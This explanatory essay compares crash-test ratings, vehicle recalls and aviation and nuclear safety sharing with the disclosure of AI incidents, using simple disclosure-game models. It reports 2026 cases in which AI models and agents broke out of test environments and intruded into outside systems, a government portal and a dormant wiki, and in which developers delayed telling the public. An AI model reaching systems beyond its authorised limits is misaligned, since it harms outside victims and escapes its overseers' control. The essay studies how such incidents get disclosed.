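# Crash-Test Ratings and Open Safety Competition as a Model for AI Incident Disclosure

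## Background: crash ratings, defect reports and AI incidents

A crash-test rating is a published grade, often in stars, for how a vehicle performs in a fixed set of tests. Government agencies, insurers and consumer groups in many countries run these tests on new models, and carmakers compete for good ratings. In the United States, the law also requires carmakers to report dangerous faults and repair them free of charge. The industry therefore has long experience of both competing openly on safety and being legally required to disclose failures. That experience is relevant to the newer question of what would lead companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems to tell the public when those systems go wrong.

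### Ratings and defect reports

When the Alder, a hypothetical small hatchback, goes on sale, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety agency, tests it for its rating programme. Engineers crash one Alder into a rigid barrier at 35 miles per hour and hit another from the side with a moving barrier. The agency then converts the readings from the crash-test dummies into a star rating. The Alder gets five stars, which its maker advertises.

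Three winters later, some Alders catch fire in their owners' driveways. Road salt has worked its way into a wiring connector, which corrodes and overheats. No crash test could have caught this, because the engineers crashed new, dry cars, and a crash test measures what happens to the people inside during an impact.

NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a booklet for car owners, describes a safety defect as a problem that poses an unreasonable risk to safety and may exist in a group of vehicles of the same design or manufacture. Examples include steering parts that break suddenly, accelerators that stick and wiring faults that cause fires. A broken air conditioner or a rusty door panel does not qualify. The statutory definition of vehicle safety also covers vehicles that nobody is driving, so fires in cars parked in driveways count. NHTSA tells owners that a fault "governed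 by software" triggers the same duties as a mechanical one if the risk is unreasonable.

Once the Alder's maker finds the defect, it must recall the car, which means notifying NHTSA, the owners and the dealers, and then fixing the defect at no charge. NHTSA administered nearly 900 recalls in 2020, covering more than 55 million vehicles and pieces of equipment. Manufacturers decide to conduct most recalls before the agency steps in. The booklet calls these decisions voluntary, but a manufacturer that discovers a safety defect must report it even if nobody has asked.

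The Alder's five stars are still accurate after the recall, because the car protects its occupants in NHTSA's staged crashes as well as it ever did. The stars describe its *rated performance*, which is how a product does in a known test before or at the point of sale. The fires are a *field failure*, which is a problem that occurs when a product is in use, whether or not any test covers it. A car can do well in tests and badly in use, or the reverse, and a buyer who looks up only the stars will learn nothing about the wiring. For years the government's website kept recalls and ratings separate, and in 2007 NHTSA was still asking for comments on a proposal to combine the two databases.

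Rated performance and field failures also differ in who knows about them first. The tester produces and publishes a crash rating, and can do so without the carmaker's cooperation. Knowledge of field failures builds up largely inside the company, in warranty claims, repair records and customer letters. Owners can complain directly to NHTSA, which monitors complaints for trends, but when the agency opens an investigation it has to ask the manufacturer for data on crashes, injuries, warranty claims and parts sales. A system for field failures therefore depends much more than a rating scheme does on what the carmaker is willing, or obliged, to hand over.

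### Where crash ratings came from

In 1978 NHTSA set up the American rating scheme, the New Car Assessment Program (NCAP), in response to a 1972 consumer-information law, the Motor Vehicle Information and Cost Savings Act. It ran the first frontal crash test in May 1979, released the first results that October and introduced star ratings with model year 1994. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008), a notice announcing changes to the programme, argues that ratings help buyers to choose and that manufacturers respond by making cars safer than the minimum federal standards require. No rule requires a car to earn five stars, so the pressure on manufacturers is supposed to come from buyers.

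The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is funded by insurers, began a second American rating scheme in 1995 to fill gaps in the government's tests (IIHS, 2025). NHTSA was already crashing cars into a barrier across their full width, which mainly tests seat belts and airbags. IIHS chose an offset crash, in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier, because that is harder on the structure. It grades cars good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it added a crash in which only a quarter of the car's width hits the barrier, after research showed that such crashes were still killing drivers of cars rated good in the earlier test. A good rating therefore covers only the types of crash that are tested.

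The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) published its first crash-test ratings, covering seven small cars, on 4 February 1997. Until then, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests* (2017), European carmakers only had to pass basic legal tests whose results nobody published, so buyers could not compare the safety of different cars. Leading manufacturers attacked the new tests as impossibly severe. Twenty years later, Max Mosley, Euro NCAP's first chairman, said that "manufacturers compete on safety rating results". Euro NCAP now rates cars from zero to five stars and keeps raising the requirements for five stars.

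Mosley describes *open safety competition*, in which firms try to win customers by showing that their products are safer. This requires more than advertising, because buyers need a measure they can compare across firms. In the car industry, independent testers supply it. The Consumer Federation of America's *Celebrating the 40th Anniversary of NHTSA's New Car Assessment Program* (2019) credits the publication of test results with getting American manufacturers to compete on safety at all. Both bodies have championed crash testing for years, and neither is a neutral judge of its success.

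Airlines are the standard example of the opposite arrangement, a *non-competition norm*, under which firms do not compete on safety and share what they learn from failures. Higgins (2025), in *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety*, traces the American norm to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which industry, labour and government bodies formed in 1997. The team decided early on that airlines would share safety data rather than compete over it, and Higgins wants AI companies to do the same. The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) had already proposed a confidential database of AI failures modelled on aviation's.

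### AI incidents

From here on, "AI incident" means an event in which an AI system causes harm, nearly causes it, or acts outside its authorised limits, in testing or in use. This definition is broad, and there is no agreed one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares existing definitions and finds that they disagree on whether to include near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts "near harm" events. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the European Union's AI Act count only harm that has happened. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, falls between these positions. It covers loss of control over a model only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury, but it covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk even if nobody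 is injured.

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, four of the largest AI developers, each disclosed that its systems had reached outside computers without permission. Most of these episodes occurred during tests of the models' hacking ability, and nobody reported a physical injury. The breadth of the definition matters because one limited to bodily harm would miss nearly all of them.

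Disclosure is a live question because outsiders have detected or revealed some AI incidents before the developer announced them. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) records several such cases. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion into its systems about a week before OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its own AI was responsible. In September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that an OpenAI agent had intruded into a government health-statistics portal three months earlier, and complained that the company had taken too long to disclose it.

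Another group of breaches allows a closer comparison because several companies learned of them at roughly the same time. The breaches dated from May and occurred in tests run by Irregular, a security startup. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular says it told the developers concerned in late July. Anthropic published on 30 July and Meta on 5 August. Google confirmed its own case on 18 September, after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. No public account explains the gap, which is consistent with either a slow internal review or a wish to keep quiet.

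These cases only partly fit the vocabulary of the car industry. Sidhu and colleagues point out that tests before release probe the failures developers anticipate, under controlled conditions, and that real use then reveals others. Cars have failures of that kind too, such as the Alder's wiring. But much of the trouble in 2026 arose during testing itself, when a model that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet was not. The nearest equivalent would be a test car that left the laboratory and hit somebody in the street. The crash would not bear on the car's star rating, and no customer would have been driving, but the public would have a fair claim to hear about it.

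AI incidents are also hard to count. A safety defect is a flaw in a car's design, and each fire in a driveway is evidence of it. An AI incident is a single event, and there is no agreed rule for when several events count as one problem. Irregular now says that the breaches disclosed by all four companies were part of the same issue. Constantin argues that this changes their meaning, since four laboratories losing control of four models would tell us about the models' capabilities, whereas one badly configured test environment tells us about how a supplier was managed. Someone who read only the first announcement could not have known which explanation applied.

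### Three positions and two claims

There are three broad views on how to get AI incidents disclosed. Supporters of open safety competition hold that if AI developers had to win customers on measured safety, as carmakers do, the safer ones would gain by publishing their records, including failures, and the rest would have to follow. Supporters of a non-competition norm reply that a firm will not share its failures with rivals who can use them in advertisements, so firms must first stop competing on safety. Supporters of compulsory reporting doubt that either competition or goodwill will bring out the most damaging facts, and want a legal duty to report, backed by penalties.

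Real industries mix these approaches. American carmakers compete on crash-test star ratings and are required to report defects, so both the first camp and the third can cite them. The group that made the airlines' agreement not to compete on safety includes their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. Anyone who argues that an arrangement works for cars or airlines still has to show which part of it makes it work.

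The claim that competition over safety makes products safer is separate from the claim that it makes firms disclose their failures. The case for crash ratings rests mostly on the first. In a 2008 notice, NHTSA reported that fewer than 30 per cent of the model-year 1979 vehicles it tested would have earned four or five stars for the driver in the frontal crash, against 98 per cent for model year 2007. If the test is a fair guide to real crashes, that is a large gain in protection. But it is not evidence about whether carmakers became more open about defects such as faulty wiring, because NHTSA ran the tests and published the grades, and the figure could rise without carmakers disclosing anything.

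The second claim needs a separate argument, which could support or undermine it. Suppose the Alder's maker has spent heavily on advertising the car's five-star rating when the first reports of fires arrive. The company may recall the car quickly, because a cover-up would destroy its reputation for safety. Or it may decide that a recall would be especially damaging to a company that sells safety, and wait to see whether the reports stop.

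## The case for competing openly on measured safety

Supporters of open safety competition expect the Alder's maker to recall the car quickly. They reason in four steps. An independent test shows buyers how safe a car is, which they could not judge themselves. Buyers then favour the safer car, and manufacturers redesign their cars to win those buyers. Only the last step concerns disclosure. Once buyers are used to seeing safety records, a company that withholds its own looks as if it has something to hide, and loses sales.

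### From the test to the drawing board

*Consumer Survey about Vehicle Choice* (McCartt and Wells, 2010), a study for IIHS, summarises the first three steps: by influencing purchases, rating programmes "pressure automakers to manufacture safer vehicles". The test matters because buyers can judge a car's paint and acceleration for themselves, but not how it performs in a crash. The maker's assurance is weak evidence, since the maker of a dangerous car would offer the same one. A grade from a body that sells no cars is more credible, and it lets buyers compare rival models on one scale.

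McCartt and Wells surveyed 928 licensed drivers by telephone in February 2010 to find out whether buyers care about safety. Eighty-six per cent said safety was very important in choosing a vehicle, second only to quality and reliability. But when the interviewers simply asked what people would look for, 21 per cent mentioned safety and 43 per cent fuel economy. More than three-quarters had seen crash-test results or ratings, and about two-thirds of those had found them useful. Only 14 per cent could name their vehicle's rating.

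A supporter can accept that last figure. Drivers have little reason to remember a grade once they have bought the car. A carmaker also sells the same design to customers who check grades and customers who don't, so a fairly small group that refuses to buy poorly graded cars can make it worthwhile to build a stronger structure for everyone. Still, people may tell an interviewer that they value safety because it is the respectable answer, so sales figures are better evidence of what they will pay for.

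The redesign step is easier to believe, because carmakers know the test in advance, which gives their engineers a definite target. But that target also limits what they improve. The Alder's maker, for example, gets no extra stars for making a wiring connector more resistant to salt.

### Ford's 1956 campaign

For decades, many American car executives would have agreed with the industry saying that "safety doesn't sell." Their usual example was Ford. For the 1956 model year, the Ford division, under Robert McNamara, promoted a package called Lifeguard Design, which included a steering wheel with a recessed hub, meant to reduce chest injuries, and door latches more likely to hold in a crash. Seat belts and a padded dashboard cost extra. Chevrolet outsold Ford that year. The joke in Detroit was that McNamara was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars, and Ford went back to advertising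 style and power.

Historians have since questioned whether safety was to blame, including Joel Eastman in *Styling vs. Safety* (1984), a history of how the industry handled crash protection. Chevrolet had already outsold Ford in 1955, before the campaign, helped by a new body and a popular V8 engine. The whole industry sold fewer cars in 1956 than in 1955, a record year. Ford's customers bought the optional belts and padding in respectable numbers for equipment that was new to them. Some accounts add that General Motors, Chevrolet's parent, pressed Ford to drop the theme. If that is right, the campaign ended partly because a rival did not want to compete on safety.

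One campaign in one bad year cannot settle whether safety sells. Ford's campaign is also a poor test of the case for competing on measured safety, because buyers had only Ford's advertising to go on. Ford drew on outside research into crash injuries, but nobody published an independent score that let shoppers compare a Ford with a Chevrolet.

### Why silence should become costly

The argument for the last step comes from economics, where it is called *unraveling*. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version in 1981, Grossman in a paper on warranties and the disclosure of product quality, and Milgrom in one on how people interpret good and bad news. In both versions, a seller knows how good its product is and can prove it. The seller may stay silent but cannot lie, perhaps because buyers can check the evidence or courts punish fraud. Grossman and Milgrom showed that sellers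 will then reveal what they know even if no law requires it, because buyers take silence as bad news.

Suppose five firms sell products with safety quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Buyers cannot tell the firms apart, think each quality equally likely, and pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If no firm discloses its quality, buyers pay 3, the average.

If disclosure is free, firm 5 discloses, because proving its quality earns it 5 instead of the five-firm average of 3. Buyers then know that any silent firm is one of the other four, whose average is 2.5, so firm 4 does better by disclosing too. That leaves firms 1 to 3, with an average of 2, and firm 3 discloses. Firm 2 follows, because buyers would otherwise value it at 1.5, its average with firm 1. Only firm 1 is left, so buyers can work out its quality without disclosure.

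Now suppose disclosure costs a firm 1.2, in audit or legal fees, for example. The table shows the price buyers pay a silent firm at each stage, and what the best silent firm would have left after paying to disclose.

| Firms still silent | Price of a silent firm | Best silent firm's return if disclosure is free | Its return if disclosure costs 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3.0 | 5 | 3.8 |
| 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.8 |
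| 1 to 3 | 2.0 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1 | −0.2 |

Firm 5 still gains by disclosing, since it earns 3.8 instead of 3. Firm 4 would at first rather stay silent, but once firm 5 has disclosed, firm 4 earns 2.8 by disclosing and only 2.5 by staying silent. Firm 3 would earn only 1.8 by disclosing, compared with 2 by staying silent, so disclosure stops there. Firms 4 and 5 disclose, and firms 1 to 3 stay silent. Buyers pay the same price to all three silent firms, which is too little for firm 3 and too much for firm 1.

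Where the process stops depends partly on how suspicious buyers were to begin with. If they already expected firm 3 to disclose, they would pay a silent firm only 1.5, and firm 3 would find it worth spending the 1.2 after all. The same costs can therefore lead firm 3 either to disclose or to stay silent. This helps the supporters' case, because more firms could disclose in an industry where buyers expect it than in one where they don't.

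### What the argument assumes

The most important assumption is that buyers know the firm has the information. With a crash test, everybody knows that the car hit the barrier and that somebody read the instruments. But buyers can't tell whether a company has had an incident that nobody outside it has seen. A company with nothing to report would also be silent, so buyers have no particular reason to think badly of a silent one.

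In a 1985 paper on disclosure, Ronald Dye worked out what happens when a firm may have no evidence of its own quality. In the five-firm example, suppose disclosure is free again, but buyers think there is an even chance that a firm has no evidence. Firms 1 and 2 then stay quiet even when they have it, because buyers pay a silent firm about 2.6. If buyers think only one firm in ten has evidence, a silent firm gets about 2.9, which is nearly the full average, so a bad firm that stays silent is penalized very little.

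OpenAI's customers were in roughly this position in the spring of 2026. Its agents took over a dormant German wiki, and company officials knew but chose not to disclose it, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard (2026). OpenAI later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. Whether or not that was right, customers could not have held the silence against OpenAI before Reuters published the story in early September.

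Unraveling also requires one firm to disclose first. In the example, firm 5 does this by proving that it is the best. A carmaker can prove that with a crash rating. An AI developer would have to prove that it has had no incidents, and it cannot do so by publishing a document, because an outsider would have to search its records to be sure. The safest developer may have no convincing way to set itself apart, in which case the others have less to fear from keeping quiet.

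Buyers must also agree on what counts as good news. A five-star crash rating is clearly better than a four-star one, but if one AI developer publishes twenty incidents and another publishes two, the first may have worse models or may simply be looking harder. In mid-September OpenAI released six reports on misbehaviour by its models, together with a framework for deciding what to disclose. The company warned that the six cases are not evidence of how often such behaviour occurs, according to a Reuters report in The Standard. A buyer who held the reports against OpenAI could be punishing it for its candour.

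Disclosing an incident can also lead to lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, and rivals can quote the report in their sales pitches. In the five-firm example, if every firm starts out silent, any disclosure cost above 2 keeps even firm 5 silent. The example assumes this cost is the same for every firm, but reporting a serious incident usually costs a company more than reporting a trivial one. Firms therefore have the strongest reason to withhold the incidents that the public most needs to know about.

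Even where all of this holds, buyers have to treat silence as a bad sign. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested whether people do this in a laboratory experiment published in 2021. One player saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could reveal or withhold it, and the other had to guess it. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second when it was accurate. Guessers were not suspicious enough of hidden numbers and guessed too high, so players with low numbers gained by hiding them. The stakes were small, and a corporate buyer with a security team may well be harder to fool. Feedback after each round also made players more sceptical, but customers get no such feedback about an incident that stays secret.

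The second step, that buyers reward safety, also holds less well for AI incidents. A crash rating describes the danger to the buyer and the buyer's passengers. The intrusion at Hugging Face harmed an outsider, and a business that rents OpenAI's models to write software was no worse off. Such a customer might still take the intrusion as a sign of what the models could do in its own systems, but that is a weaker motive than a car buyer's fear for their own family.

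Most of these assumptions hold well enough for rated performance, but they are doubtful for field failures and for incidents that only the company knows about. In those cases, open competition needs an outside source of information before buyers can penalize companies for not disclosing.

### Who makes the case for AI

In the best-known versions of this view, AI companies and their critics argue that competition will make products safer. They say much less about disclosing incidents, and when they do discuss it, they rely on something other than competition to bring it about.

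Anthropic calls its version a "race to the top". Its *Making AI systems you can rely on* says the company wants a dynamic in which developers "must compete to develop the most safe and secure AI systems", and adds that the market agrees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the strategy as showing that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that safety becomes "something on which AI companies compete". Carmakers compete on star ratings in a similar way, but they have to satisfy NHTSA or IIHS, while Anthropic sets much of the standard itself.

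Anthropic often says that rivals copied its safety framework, a published policy on handling dangerous capabilities. *Don't rely on a race to the top* replies that Meta published its own framework 17 months after Anthropic did, which is slow for a race. Its larger objection is that pressure to be safer does not ensure that every developer is safe enough, though it grants that Anthropic has not claimed otherwise. Competition can also weaken safety commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic loosened a pledge to delay dangerous development, so that it would no longer hold back if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (The Star, *Anthropic drops hallmark safety pledge in race with AI peers*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now thinks the race is insufficient, and in an essay he calls on the industry to slow the growth of model capabilities.

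On incidents, Amodei sounds more like a supporter of the non-competition norm. At Salesforce's Dreamforce conference on 15 September, he argued that when a rival's brakes fail, every carmaker should stop and review its own practices (Antena 3, *Război între Anthropic și Nvidia pe tema AI*). "It's very tempting to attack your competitor," he said, but he thought it more responsible for a company to look at its own record (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). He also asked the industry to "recommit to transparency" (ITPro, 2026, *Dreamforce 2026 showed AI safety is the new big tech battleground*). In a statement on American leadership in AI, he wrote that AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress, so Anthropic had supported California's SB 53, which makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. Anthropic does want more disclosure,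 then, but it looks to restraint among rivals and to legislation to achieve it.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, relies much more heavily on the market. On the day of Amodei's remarks, he replied to the calls for a slowdown in a post, arguing that people will not want agents that are "misaligned with them" and ignore their requests. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote (quoted in Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). As evidence, he cited Meta's decision to hold back its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security. He added that developers face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, which Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) also reports.

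His market argument is strongest for failures that users can see. Somebody whose agent books the wrong flight or deletes the wrong files can switch to a rival. But a user has no way to notice that a model broke into another company's computers during a test, because the model would still follow the user's instructions as well as before. Liability could cover that case, but only if the victim learns who was responsible, and it is a legal pressure that would work without any competition on safety. Zuckerberg also recommends independent evaluators, who could supply something like the crash test in the first step. Zuckerberg (2026) does not mention telling the public about incidents.

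Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice, said on a podcast in September 2026 that AI firms can make their products safe and secure without coordinating. His remarks, quoted in a legal briefing on Mondaq, were a response to companies that wanted an antitrust exemption so that they could cooperate on safety. He added that the law already permits legitimate collaboration of that kind. Firms that can make safe products on their own will not necessarily publish their failures on their own, and Kanter does not argue in the quoted remarks that they will.

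Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, also doubts that AI companies need special treatment. People sometimes group her with Kanter for this, but her reason is different. She argued on 14 September that existing laws are enough to deal with "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" and that AI has no exemption from them. Her argument supports enforcing the law against unsafe products, and someone could accept it without caring whether developers compete on safety.

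## The case for agreeing not to compete on safety

In the five-firm example, bad news about one firm hurts only that firm. Supporters of a non-competition norm think this is rarely true in industries with dangerous products. After a disaster, customers, voters and legislators tend to lose confidence in the whole industry, so companies suffer for a rival's mistake. Economists call the public standing that firms share a *collective reputation*. When it matters enough, a firm protects itself by telling its rivals what went wrong so they can avoid repeating it, and it gains nothing by advertising a rival's failure.

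The Volkswagen emissions scandal gives some idea of how large the effect can be. In September 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. *Firms and Collective Reputation*, by Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues, estimated that the scandal reduced other German carmakers' US sales by about 105,000 vehicles. Some buyers switched from Volkswagen to BMW or Mercedes-Benz, but the damage to the reputation of German cars outweighed this gain. Carmakers from other countries did not share that reputation, and some may have benefited. A rival's failure can therefore hurt or help a firm, depending on whether the public sees the two companies as similar.

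### A two-firm example

Suppose two firms, A and B, each earn 10. Each has found and fixed a different fault that the other's product still has. If a firm shares what it found, its rival can fix the fault in time; otherwise the rival has an accident. An accident moves customers worth 2 from the firm that had it to the other firm, and costs both firms 3 in lost public trust.

If both firms share, neither has an accident and each earns 10. If A keeps quiet while B shares, B has an accident. A wins customers worth 2 from B but loses 3 in trust, which leaves it with 9. B loses those customers and also 3 in trust, which leaves it with 5. If both keep quiet, both have accidents. The customers they win from each other cancel out, but each firm loses 3 in trust for each of the two accidents, so each earns 4.

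The table compares these profits with those in an otherwise identical industry where each firm loses only 1 in trust when an accident happens.

| Firm A | Firm B | Profits of A and B if an accident costs each 3 in trust | Profits of A and B if it costs each 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Shares | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Keeps quiet | Shares | 9 and 5 | 11 and 7 |
| Shares | Keeps quiet | 5 and 9 | 7 and 11 |
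| Keeps quiet | Keeps quiet | 4 and 4 | 8 and 8 |

When the loss of trust is 3, A does better by sharing whatever B does. It earns 10 instead of 9 if B shares, and 5 instead of 4 if B keeps quiet. B is in the same position, so both share without needing a pact or a law. When the loss of trust is 1, A does better by keeping quiet. It earns 11 instead of 10 if B shares, and 8 instead of 7 if B keeps quiet. Both firms then keep quiet and earn 8 each, although they would each have earned 10 if both had shared. Each firm therefore shares if it would lose more in trust than it would gain in customers when its rival has an accident.

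Firms in the low-trust-loss industry have good reason to agree to share incident reports, but just as much reason to break the agreement. The other firm would struggle to catch a violation because, like buyers, it cannot tell whether a firm that reports nothing had no incidents or hid them.

The example also assumes that sharing costs nothing. Go back to a trust loss of 3, but suppose that a firm can quote a rival's report in its advertising and win customers worth 1.5 from it. If B shares, A now earns 10.5 by keeping quiet and advertising B's failure, against 10 if both share and each advertises the other's. If B keeps quiet, A earns 3.5 by sharing and 4 by keeping quiet. Silence pays in both cases, even though the shared loss of trust is as large as before. If the firms can rely on each other not to use the reports in this way, the original numbers return and both share. This is why supporters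 of the norm want firms to stop competing on safety first, and expect the sharing to follow. (Advertising a rival's failure might also remind the public that the whole technology is dangerous, in which case it would win fewer customers than the example assumes.)

In *Why is aviation so safe?*, Ranson (2026) describes a similar game between two airlines, in which sharing is also the best strategy. The airlines earn $1 million each if neither shares safety information with the other and the public, and $2 million each if both do. An airline that shares alone earns $3 million, because the public trusts it more, and its rival makes a loss. Ranson admits that this is simplistic. The game also fits oddly with the non-competition norm, since his airlines share to take passengers from each other or to avoid losing them.

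### Airlines and nuclear operators

Higgins attributes the airlines' safety to finding the precursors of accidents before anybody is hurt. Analysts search data from ordinary flights for patterns such as runway approaches that are too fast or badly aligned, and aviation workers can file anonymous reports without fear of punishment. He puts the risk of dying on a US airline at less than 1 in 98 million, but aircraft, training and regulation all improved over the same decades, so we can't tell from this figure how much the airlines' agreement not to compete on safety contributed. He wants every AI product to have a button that sends a user's report of an unsafe result to both the developer and a shared safety organisation. The button would miss a model that breaks out of a test, since no user sees it happen.

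The American nuclear industry is a closer match for the argument about shared reputation. In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the reactor core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that 18 months earlier a very similar sequence had begun at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators caught it in time. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, had urged their company to warn other plants, but no warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The engineers' memos stalled inside the company, and nobody seems to have held the warning back to gain an advantage. This suggests that even firms with every reason to share information need someone whose job is to pass it on.

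The Three Mile Island accident hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. Public support for nuclear power fell from 69 per cent in 1977 to 46 per cent in 1979, according to *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, a Live Science opinion piece by the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj. In December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects its own members. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes its methods. Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other power companies visit each plant, watch people work and grade what they find. INPO also circulates analyses of problems at individual plants. Its members' chief executives learn how their plants compare at a private meeting, where a poor grade is embarrassing. In a sense, then, the operators do compete on safety, but they compete for the respect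 of their peers, and customers never see the grades.

The public does not see INPO's reports either. A campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, spent years trying to obtain reports that INPO had voluntarily given to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could keep them confidential, partly because companies might stop sharing such material if it became public. That concern may well be right, which is a problem for anyone who hopes that a non-competition norm will produce public disclosure, since INPO gets operators to be candid with each other by promising to keep what they share confidential.

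INPO also had a regulator behind it. Rees describes how INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to change much. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. With the reactors shut, INPO's pressure on the owner's board worked much better than its earlier criticism had, and senior executives left.

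Bhardwaj wants AI developers to evaluate one another's models and share safety information, but he accepts that this can become a cartel or a publicity exercise. He thinks it works only alongside independent verification and public authority, and he wants governments to make incident reporting mandatory. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, has also proposed that rival laboratories test one another's models before release, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). AI developers would find this kind of cooperation harder than the nuclear operators did, because they compete for the same customers. Most American power companies in 1979 had a local monopoly, so a competitor's accident brought them almost no customers, and the 2 in the two-firm example would have been close to zero.

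### Two proposals for AI

Some technology companies have already proposed a confidential exchange for reports of AI failures. On 4 August 2026, members of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition formed days after the Hugging Face intrusion, published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat worked on it. The exchange, described in the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026), would collect reports of incidents and near misses, warn the organisations affected, look for controls that keep failing and publish advice on fixing them. The paper cites NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation as a model.

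According to Cybersecurity Dive, the draft would give members 72 hours to tell customers about a credible exposure of their data, four business days to report an incident to the exchange, and 30 days to publish a preliminary report, subject to security considerations. The publication requirement goes further than INPO, which keeps its findings private.

A company's reasons to report are less clear. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes using NASA's system after he strayed into restricted airspace. NASA protected his identity and had no power to punish him, and filing promptly gained him limited immunity for an honest mistake. SAFE would have no neutral public body in NASA's place. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) points out that it also has no formal safe harbour, which would legally protect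 a company that volunteers damaging details. The alliance is counting on cybersecurity's existing habit of sharing threat intelligence, and an Nvidia security executive told Axios that people "want to share".

One reader told Accascina that lawmakers were unlikely to offer AI companies immunity after a summer of escaped models, and asked what SAFE could offer instead. Accascina called this a very good point and said SAFE would at least provide a common record. He worries that members will learn the lessons while everyone else keeps making the same mistakes. He wants the reports to stay confidential but the lessons to be public by default, and he doesn't want the company concerned to be able to veto publication by itself.

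SAFE was still a draft in early September, when the alliance's website listed it as a current request for comments. The alliance has grown to more than 100 companies, and hundreds more are waiting for approval. But Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported on 9 October that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were not members. Those are the four developers whose models broke into outside systems in 2026. Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, conceded that somebody will always ask whether sharing is "the best thing for my company".

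Three of the absent companies are planning their own industry standards body. In July, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed one with US government backing, and on 15 September OpenAI said it was working on one with Anthropic and Google. Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The body's provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

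Li Jia writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the report, that the founders want SAFA to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, work out how companies should carry out promises they have already made, and accredit auditors. The reporting rules matter most for disclosure, but the founders have not said whether companies would report to the public, to SAFA or only to each other. As of late September, they had also not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself and were still discussing who might lead it.

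The founders' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). FINRA is a private body, but the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it, and a broker who deals with the public generally has to join. A version of SAFA without government oversight would lack both features. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open models do not expect to be in the first round of evaluations, and some people in the industry fear that the standards will become a barrier to smaller competitors. Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination altogether.

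The large developers already have one channel for sharing information, the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. Its members exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, including weaknesses such as a method for getting around a model's safeguards. The Forum does not require a member to tell the others or the public that its own model has broken into someone's computers.

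### When cooperation hides collusion

Competitors who meet to discuss safety may also agree on other things, and carmakers have a record of doing so. In three notable cases, none about crash safety, carmakers cooperated on a quality of the car that the public cared about, and the authorities accused them of using the arrangement to avoid improving or advertising it.

In January 1969 the US Department of Justice sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over pollution controls. The companies had described their work as a joint effort against smog, and from 1955 they let one another use their pollution-control patents without royalties. The complaint in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association* alleged that they had also agreed to install new equipment only on dates that suited all of them, and to limit publicity about their individual research.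 According to the government, they could have fitted one device nationwide on 1962 models but agreed to wait a year. The companies denied wrongdoing and settled that autumn by a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept without a trial. The decree banned such agreements, but no court ruled on the allegations.

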